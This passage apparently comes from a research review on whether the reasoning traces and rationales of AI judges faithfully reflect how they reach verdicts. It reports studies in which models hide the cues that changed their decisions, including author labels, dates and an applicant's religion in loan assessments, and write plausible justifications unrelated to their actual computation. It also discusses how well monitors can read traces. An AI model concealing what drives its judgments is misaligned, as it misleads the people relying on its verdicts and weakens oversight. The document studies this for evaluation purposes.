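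A measure of necessity, which compared each model's answers with and without access to its trace, reversed the ranking. The trace made less difference to the answers of Qwen3-8B, the model that acknowledged more hints. Jia and colleagues conclude that the necessity measure is biased. Alternatively, acknowledging hints and depending on the trace may be different properties, so that a model can disclose its influences in a trace that hardly affects its answers. Comparing two models cannot settle which explanation is right.

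### When answers depend on the written steps

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes and paraphrased them. They found that the influence of the written reasoning on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined whether difficulty explains the variation. Their main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B and questions it had answered correctly in at least three steps:

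1. They made one step false, for example by changing a number, reversing a conclusion or confidently asserting a wrong answer.
2. They deleted everything after the false step and had the model continue from there.
3. They recorded whether the model carried the error into a wrong answer, corrected it openly, or reached the right answer without comment.

They then repeated the experiment with two other models. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer:

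| Questions | Gemma's accuracy before the edits | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the written steps mattered more on harder questions. However, the school mathematics questions had numerical errors and the others had verbal ones, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations of error type and task on Gemma. Verbal errors in school mathematics led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time. The pattern also held within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. The rate of wrong answers there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global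 facts".

The last example suggests another explanation, since questions about global facts mostly require knowledge rather than long reasoning. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident false statement in its trace because it has no better information. Following the text would then be a sign of uncertainty and wouldn't show that the model had originally reached its answer step by step. Jia and Mu define difficulty by the model's own accuracy, which they acknowledge mixes task difficulty with model ability.

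The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two people labelled 500 continuations by hand. In a random sample of these, errors led to a wrong answer in 24% of the hard reasoning cases. The figure from the automatic labels was higher, at 44%, because the software had marked some right answers as wrong. The order of the three test sets stayed the same, with 15% for academic subjects and none for school mathematics. The DeepSeek model, whose training emphasised reasoning, carried over fewer errors and didn't show the same order across the test sets. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

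This result helps a reader decide how much a mistake in a rationale should count against the verdict. If the model could easily reach the verdict without the faulty step, the mistake is little reason to reject the verdict, as in the triangle example, where the model went on to use the correct length. If the task was hard for the model, a wrong step is more likely to have led to a wrong verdict, so it is a stronger reason to reject the verdict.

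Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, looked for a cause in the training data. They trained very small models on two-step sums in which numbers start again at 0 after 96, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

Researchers trained models on worked sums, replacing the first number in the middle step with a random one in some of the examples. They then altered the middle step in new sums. A model that uses its written reasoning should calculate its answer from the altered step, while one that ignores it should calculate from the original sum. The models followed the written step when few training examples were corrupted, but learned to ignore it above a certain level of corruption.

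The models skipped the written step less often when the sums were longer, because longer sums are harder to learn to solve directly and the written step is more useful. These models had only three layers and a single reasoning step, so the exact thresholds don't apply to an AI judge. But a judge trained on written rationales may also learn to write a rationale and grade without using it if the rationales in its training data are often wrong while the grades are right.

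### Steps that look important

Even when a trace influenced the answer, a reader may misjudge which part of it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step as the change it made to the chance of reaching the model's final answer. If s is the text so far and a is the next step, its importance is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from s and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding a. To estimate each chance, they had the model complete the text 50 times from that point and counted how many completions gave the same answer.

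In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This didn't change the probability that it would reach its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and that probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences look like ordinary self-checking, but only the second led the model to find a wrong sign.

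Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it almost certainly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In mathematics solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. They then tested whether AI judges could find these steps by reading the solutions. The best judge without special training did better than random guessing, but its score was only about one-ninth of what the measurements would have allowed.

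Models trained specifically for this task did better, mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important in those solutions, 55–60% were consequential, close to the highest achievable figure. In solutions with right answers, the figure was only 8–16%, compared with an achievable 72%. Their success on wrong answers may come partly from an easy clue, since the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer.

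A step can be logically essential and still have an importance of zero on this measure. If the model would almost always have written an equivalent step anyway, the chance of reaching the answer was already high before the step appeared. Low importance therefore means only that this particular step didn't change the outcome, and the model may still have needed some reasoning to reach the answer.

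People seem to find it hard to tell which steps in a rationale influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants which earlier step in a trace had influenced a later one, and determined the right answer by experimenting on the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On questions where they largely agreed with each other, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. So if several reviewers agree on the key step in a rationale, that is weak evidence that the step was key for the model.

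### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of a model's answer unless separate tests confirm it. One reason they give is that a model processes many things in parallel and may follow several routes to an answer at once, while a chain of thought presents a single sequence of steps. They add that the direct evidence for this account comes mostly from smaller models.

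*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that almost 25% of papers about chain-of-thought reasoning relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe. A later version, which used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers, put the share at 21.7% overall and 40% among the 35 medical papers, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method. The later version treats this reliance as a concern but still recommends using traces for communication and for monitoring a model's behaviour.

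In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether a trace contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, even if it leaves something out. METR suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or memory, rather than as the model's account of itself. In its experiments, models could use clues to answer questions that were otherwise infeasible. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

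Barez and colleagues agree that a model may have to write down intermediate steps on a complex task, and that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. But they point out that a model can need to write a trace without needing the trace's content. In some experiments, models solved more problems when researchers added meaningless filler such as rows of dots, which gave the models more computation without any readable reasoning. In others, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

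The experiments on difficulty support METR's position on this point. In the harder arithmetic task, changing one number in the trace led Gemma to a wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. The change would have had little effect if only the length of the trace mattered. Similarly, Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost every solution to problems from a difficult mathematics competition, but found them less often in solutions to easier problems.

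The evidence supports Barez and colleagues on what a person can learn by reading a rationale. The hint experiments show that a trace can omit the factor that changed the answer, and neither people nor AI judges reliably identify the steps that mattered. METR's monitor also had an easier task than most readers of a rationale, because it was checking for one known behaviour. Someone who reads a judge's reasoning to learn why an essay got a low grade doesn't know in advance which factor to look for.

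The two positions are therefore largely compatible. A trace is most informative when the model could not have reached its answer without the written steps and the reader knows what to look for. Either way, treating the trace as a full account of the answer requires further tests.

### How closely grading resembles these tasks

An AI judge can often grade without writing any steps, as it does whenever it generates the verdict first. *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, an article in the trade publication The Decoder, reports that models obscured their reasoning more often on tasks that required little of it. Forming an overall impression of an essay's quality seems closer to such a task than to competition mathematics.

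Du and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to grading than the mathematics is. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with extended reasoning on, 100 personal accounts of a conflict and had it judge whether each writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a cue that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue in 95% of cases. In the example they show, the verdict was almost certain from the start and stayed that way, whatever the model wrote next. The model was very small and the cue was explicit, so the percentages may not apply to a current judge. Other experiments use irrelevant cues to test AI judges directly for the same weakness.

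Other parts of an assessment need written steps. A judge may form an impression of a trial at once, but it has to find and compare several figures to establish that 18% of participants dropped out of one arm and 6% out of the other. The same applies to checking a proof or counting how many advertisements exceed a character limit. A single rationale can therefore contain a calculation that the judge needed and an overall grade that it would have given anyway. Readers have more reason to believe that the calculation helped produce the judge's findings, but the judge may still have ignored those findings when it chose the grade.

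Developers can avoid this problem for some verdicts by computing them from the judge's answers with a fixed rule, as *ROBoto2* does. Young describes a related framework, Faithful CoT by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it, so the answer follows from the program. The framework doesn't explain why the model wrote that particular program, and it doesn't work for open-ended judgments that nobody can express as code.

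Where no such rule exists, a developer can run the same judge on the same work with and without written reasoning. If the verdicts often differ, and those reached after reasoning agree better with qualified graders, the reasoning is contributing to the verdicts. If the verdicts nearly always match, the judge didn't need to write out its reasoning to reach them, and readers should treat that reasoning much like a post-hoc explanation. This test describes the judge's verdicts in general, so any single verdict may be an exception.

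### Sound arguments in unfaithful rationales

A rationale that fails these tests may still contain a good argument for the verdict. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, yet a doctor can check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. Barez and colleagues warn that the explanation may also lead the doctor to trust the model too much, and may hide systematic errors that would show up only in the model's actual computation.

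How useful an unfaithful trace is to a reader depends on what is wrong with it. Barez and colleagues treat a trace that invents reasons for a hinted answer as actively misleading. They consider a trace partly useful if it contains a silently corrected mistake, and useful after validation if it leaves out a shortcut.

Suppose a judge rates the fictional trial "some concerns" because its authors are unknown, but justifies the rating by writing that 18% of participants left the treatment arm and 6% left the control arm. The reader can confirm both figures in the report and decide whether the gap justifies the rating. If it does, the rating is well supported, even though the judge gave it for a bad reason. But the same judge might rate an identical trial by famous authors "low risk" and cite the overall dropout of 12%. Checking the figures in each rationale would not reveal that the authors'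 names had changed the rating.

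## How the rationales of AI judges respond to irrelevant cues

To test whether an irrelevant cue affects a judge's ratings, researchers change the cue but not the work being judged. The cue may be an author label, a date or a prestige badge.

### Cue invariance

Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if changing such a cue affects neither its verdicts nor its explanations. Let x be the fixed texts, c the cue, v the verdict and r the rationale. The two conditions are

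P(v | x, c) = P(v | x)

E[φ(r) | x, c] = E[φ(r) | x]

The upper formula means that each verdict is as likely with the cue as without it. In the lower one, φ is a measurable property of the rationale, such as its length or the frequency of praise for detail, and E is the average over many runs, which should also be the same with and without the cue.

Suppose a reviewer runs the judge 100 times on the fictional trial report and gets "low risk" 90 times. The reviewer then deletes the journal's name and gets "low risk" only 60 times. Most rationales cite the overall dropout of 12% when the name is present, but more of them cite the 18 and 6 people who left the two arms once it is deleted. Both conditions fail, although none of the rationales mentions the journal.

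*Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, found that identical manuscripts received lower quality scores in every field when the authors appeared to work at low-prestige institutions. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and less certain.

Tapwal and colleagues treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that rated every trial "low risk" and always gave the same reason would satisfy both formulas.

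### An experiment with labelled summaries

Tapwal and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr) on a new collection of 1,000 summaries. The models judged pairs of summaries of the same document, with one labeled as coming from a language model ("LLM") and the other from an older method that extracts sentences from the text ("TradML").

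The judges almost always preferred real LLM summaries to real extracts, so a preference for the "LLM" label could have reflected quality. Most of the experiments therefore used two versions of a summary written by the same model. Two annotators each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **True:** summary 1 has the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label "TradML". When one model wrote both summaries, the second label is in fact false.
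- **Flipped:** the labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry badges that look credible but say nothing about their quality.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and gives another verdict.

The judges worked in three ways. In direct judging, they gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In criterion-guided judging, the prompt told them to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third way was a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, which has four steps:

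1. **Write notes.** For each summary and criterion, the judge writes a short note and quotes or points to the exact passage that supports it. It gives no scores and no verdict.
2. **Lock the notes.** From here on, the judge may not change them.
3. **Score from the notes alone.** The judge gives each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion without adding evidence.
4. **Rank.** The summary with the higher total wins, and a one-sentence justification must refer to the locked notes.

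In the trial example, the judge would have to quote what the report says about withdrawals before rating it, but the judge could still quote only half the sentence.

The table shows the range across the five judges:

| | Direct | Criterion-guided | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when there were no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts that changed after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
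| Shift toward a summary with padding | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift toward a summary in a more confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Rationales that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Rationales that echoed the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Padding and confident wording swayed judges most when the judges were guided by a list of criteria. The criteria may give a judge more places to reward style, for instance by counting repetition as completeness. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges gave an assertive tone too much credit on criteria such as fluency.

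*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), by contrast, compared models with and without a thinking mode and found that reasoning first seemed to make them less sensitive to length and order. The results may differ because of the prompts. The criterion-guided prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print asks for the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes, so their judges may have done little reasoning before they decided.

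### Did the judges follow the labels?

To measure the influence of labels, Tapwal and colleagues compare each labelled condition with the blind one:

label anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

L is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the labels favour, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. Decreases count as 0. The study assumes that the "LLM" label is the favourable one.

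With true labels, direct judging had the highest possible value, 1.00, for all five models. With flipped labels, the value was about 0. The raw counts help to explain this odd result. They show how often direct judging preferred summary 1:

| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled "LLM" | Summary 1 labelled "TradML" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
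| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

All five judges favoured summary 1 under both sets of labels, although swapping the labels should have reversed the preference of any judge that followed them. The swap made a difference of 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and none for the other three. In criterion-guided judging, the difference was never more than about 2 points.

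A fixed preference for the first position would also favour summary 1 regardless of the labels' content, but it would have to appear only when the prompt contains labels. Tapwal and colleagues state that they randomised the order, and the judges split almost evenly without labels. Whatever the cause, the presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their content.

The reveal-after results have a similar problem. In separate runs of direct judging, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time, with both flipped and true labels. Yet when they saw the true labels after giving a verdict, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr changed 82%. The labels alone can't easily explain this, since both judges always chose summary 1 when they saw the same labels from the start. The request for another verdict may have caused many of the changes. The judges were never asked again without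 new labels, so the study can't separate the two effects.

The study reports no confidence intervals. With 1,000 comparisons per judge, the sampling error for a figure such as 76% is about 3 points either way, so chance does not explain the gap between the locked protocol and the other two. It is less certain whether the gap would appear with bigger models, other tasks or differently worded prompts.

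The evidence on the wording of explanations is weaker. For verdicts that stayed the same when labels appeared, software tested whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. The share closer to the favoured label was about 43% for Mistral, 25–35% for Llama and at most 10% for the rest. These figures don't show that labels shaped the wording, because none exceeds half and there is no matching figure for explanations written without labels.

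### What locking the notes achieves

Ties explain much of the stability of Proof-Before-Preference. With flipped labels, it called 82–92% of the pairs ties. Most of those ties were probably correct, since the annotators had found nearly all the pairs they checked equally good. But Tapwal and colleagues don't report how often the protocol picks the better summary when there is a clear difference. That figure matters because a protocol that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by the cues but would never identify the better summary.

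Gemma also changed 22% of its locked verdicts (220 of 1,000) after the true labels appeared. With flipped labels, all but 77 of its 1,000 verdicts had been ties. If both figures refer to the same comparisons, at least 143 ties became preferences once the labels changed.

The protocol may have a weakness, because its printed prompt still shows the labels. The labels could influence the notes before the lock takes effect, and a score based only on those notes would reflect that influence. A developer can avoid this by removing the labels, but can't remove padding or a confident tone without rewriting the work.

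Other research supports collecting evidence before scoring. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes RULERS, a method that fixes the grading criteria in advance and ties scores to evidence. Removing either feature lowered performance. However, RULERS was designed to match human scores, not to resist irrelevant cues.

A judge can write evidence down without using it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that could decline to take a side on a claim. In one condition, the judges listed the evidence for and against the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side 33 times and had listed evidence for the other side in 23 of them. Some of these verdicts may have been justified, because one side's evidence can outweigh the other's. Still, a reader should check both that the notes are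 accurate and that the verdict follows from them.

### How often rationales mention the cue

When a cue changes a verdict, a faithful rationale should mention the cue. This would violate the lower of the two invariance formulas, because the rationale's content would change with the cue, but readers would at least know that the cue had influenced the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured how often this happens. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Labels described each text's source or date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers swapped the two labels and recorded the change in how often the judge chose the first text. They also counted the rationales that referred to the label. These are the results for two kinds of label on the stories:

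| Judge | Shift toward "new" (2025) over "old" (1950) | Rationales that mentioned the date | Shift toward "educated" author | Rationales that mentioned education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
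| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

The percentages cover all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label did not change, so they don't measure how often a judge admitted the label's influence, but they do limit how high that rate could be. Qwen's shift of 74 points means that swapping the education labels changed at least 74 of the 100 verdicts. Only 26 of its 200 rationales mentioned education, so in at least 48 of those cases neither rationale mentioned the factor that had changed the verdict.

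Rationales mentioned labels in 10% of cases on average for factual questions and 2% for stories. But education came up in 76% of Qwen's rationales for factual answers and 58% of Gemma's. Labels could still affect verdicts when rationales mentioned them. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's rationales on factual questions, and its verdicts shifted by 37 points.

When a rationale mentions a cue, that also doesn't prove the cue influenced the judge's choice. Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

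The study's design may have discouraged the judges from mentioning the labels. They had to choose a response first and then briefly explain why it was better, so their rationales were post-hoc, and they were not asked what else had influenced them. Some of the labels are also not clearly irrelevant, since a 1950 answer to a scientific question may well be out of date. A judge could reasonably consider the date, but people reading its rationale would need to know that it had done so.

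*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study with a similar design, tested source and date labels on GPT-4o and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When labels attributed the first story to a human and the second to a language model, Gemini chose the first story 83 times out of 100. With the labels swapped, it chose the first story 61 times. No rationale from either model mentioned a label in any condition.

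### Evidence from newer models

Models from 2025 have also failed to mention factors that changed their decisions when they assessed applications. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loans and university admissions. The study's software proposes factors that might matter, creates two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and finds the pairs where the decision flips. It then checks whether the reasoning cited that factor as a justification. This comes closer to measuring how often models acknowledge a factor that influenced them than a count over all rationales does.

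In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. In the published example, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and argued in the other that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either argument might convince a reader who saw only that one.

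This evidence is less one-sided than the results for labels. The software reports a factor as hidden only if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases, so its findings don't represent typical behaviour. In 83% of the model-factor pairs where it reported no hidden influence, it had excluded the factor because the model cited it openly. The hidden effects in hiring were also small, about 3 to 5 percentage points. Models may be more open about factors that an assessor could properly consider, such as language skills.

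Judges from 2026 resist several familiar cues. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also sent each original prompt twice, which provides the kind of control missing from the reveal-after test:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a repeat

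For each of the 2026 judges, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. Famous model names and claims of majority support did not bias any of the 2026 judges by the study's standard, which requires clear evidence of more than 5 changed verdicts in 100.

An emotional tone or an invented citation could still turn the judges against the better answer. All five penalised padding on the better answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. On questions with definite answers, rewriting one response lowered the 2026 judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%, averaged over the tests of padding and tone. Some of this may be sound judgment, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear and an invented source is a reason for doubt.

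Lukassen and colleagues measured verdicts, but not whether the explanations mentioned the cue. The evidence therefore shows that several models from 2024 and 2025 left cues unmentioned, with clear exceptions, but it doesn't show whether the newest judges do the same.

Telling a judge to ignore a cue may not stop the cue from influencing it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges moved toward earlier scores shown alongside the work, even when the prompt told them to disregard those scores. Judges that use tools to investigate can also be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave such judges a false "pre-screening" verdict and sorted the resulting errors into three kinds: the judge trusted the verdict too much, invented evidence, or investigated less well. A reader can catch invented evidence by checking it against the source,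 but this check may not reveal that a judge stopped investigating too early, because every statement in its rationale may be true.

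## How people judge an answer when they read a rationale

A rationale affects what happens to a piece of work only by influencing whether the reader accepts the verdict, rejects it or looks further. Most studies of this decision use answers to questions rather than quality grades. Participants see an AI system's answer, with or without a rationale, and decide whether it is right. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can count the participants' mistakes, which is much harder to do for a grade on an essay. The results apply to AI judges only to the extent that accepting a grade is like accepting an answer.

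### What trust ratings leave out

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with the help of an AI assistant. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 presented their suggestions in 11 styles, including some with no reason, some with a reason before or after the headline, and some with a reason the model had been told to make up. When participants rated each response by itself, the style did not significantly affect how strongly they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the made-up reasons below the ordinary ones, but above a response that only claimed the model had thought carefully.

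People who use an AI judge usually see one rationale at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to everyday use. But no headline is right or wrong, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary explanations matched the models' actual reasoning, which they acknowledge may not be true.

People can rate wrong answers as just as well justified as right ones, even when the questions have clear right answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified each answer. Answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

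Counting how often people accept an answer is better than asking about trust, but an overall acceptance rate still mixes good decisions with bad ones. Let a and b again be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, and let q be the share of all answers that are right. The formula used for the CSIRO study of tables about threatened animals then becomes

accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

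A rationale can raise people's accuracy without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Let q be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that people accept, and b the share of wrong answers that they accept. If a rationale raises both a and b by d, accuracy changes by (2q − 1)d. For example, if 90% of the answers are right and people accept 10 percentage points more of both kinds, their accuracy rises by 8 points. A study therefore needs to report a and b separately, so that readers can calculate the likelihood ratio a / b.

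Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging people's reliance on an AI by its outcome and judging the strategy behind it. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time will accept all of its mistakes, but may have had a better use for the hours that checking would have taken.

### Rationales for hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow a rationale but could not easily solve the problem themselves. So they recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

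Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one type of rationale, which was either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw | Judgments that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *Likelihood ratio (arithmetic)* |
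|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The share of wrong answers accepted (b) can also be calculated from accuracy and the share of right answers accepted (a). Half the answers were right, so b = a + 1 − 2 × accuracy. For the trace group, accuracy was 60.4%, and a second table in the paper lists a, which it calls recall, as 76.0%. So b = 0.760 + 1 − 1.208, or 55.2%, compared with 54.0% by direct count. The paper's tables differ from one another by up to about 1.5 points, which is too little to affect the comparison.

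People who saw a reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. They were as accurate as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. These results do not fit the claim by Palod and colleagues that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The claim fits the argument for the answer somewhat better, since people who saw it accepted more answers of both kinds, but the increase was 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones.

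Palod and colleagues also claim that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their figures, false trust was higher with the answer alone (47.3%) than with the trace (41.9%) or the argument for the answer (43.9%). They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right from wrong. If so, the rationales gave the other groups some useful information.

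None of these differences is certain. Each group made about 200 judgments, roughly 100 of them on wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted is 44% to 63% with the trace and 44% to 64% with the answer alone, so the trace could have made people noticeably more or less gullible without the study detecting it. In a regression, the group with the answer alone was significantly less accurate than the group with arguments for and against (p = 0.032). In a simpler comparison in the same paper, that gap was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The paper doesn't test the trace against the answer alone, but that test would probably have given a similar result, since the trace group was as accurate as the group with arguments for and against.

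The likelihood ratios matter more than the ranking of the formats, because even the highest, 1.44, would raise an 80% chance that an answer is right to only 85%. Participants who said they could not solve a problem were 47% accurate when they saw only the answer and 51% to 59% accurate when they saw a rationale, depending on the rationale. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were 80% accurate without one.

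Participants said that 83% of the arguments for the answer helped them understand how the model had reached it, compared with only 56.5% of the traces, even though only the traces came from the model that had produced the answer. Whether participants found a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. They judged 87% of the answers with helpful traces to be correct, but the published figures imply that only about 55% were, compared with about 44% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful.

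Kim and colleagues found a similar belief in interviews before their experiment. Nine of 16 people who had answered questions with ChatGPT thought its explanations were at least partly accurate accounts of how it reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, Theta's answers came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations when prompted to explain why a given answer was correct, even if it was wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. An answer counts as accepted here if the participant submitted the same answer as Theta.

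| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *Likelihood ratio (arithmetic)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

A likelihood ratio below 1 means people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often looked more natural. Comparing the rows is therefore more useful than looking at the ratios themselves.

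Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this benefit, as acceptance of wrong answers went back up from 68% to 77%. Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

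Participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time and accepted Theta's answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them were correct 24% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people chose to open more sources. The search tool that supplied the links had received the same prompts as ChatGPT, so for wrong answers it searched for reasons why they were right.

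Readers could check an explanation for contradictions without looking anything up. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. One of these, generated by Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

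The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so the questions may explain part of the difference. No explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction, so the results don't show how many right answers people would reject for that reason. Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved.

### Faster decisions about factual claims

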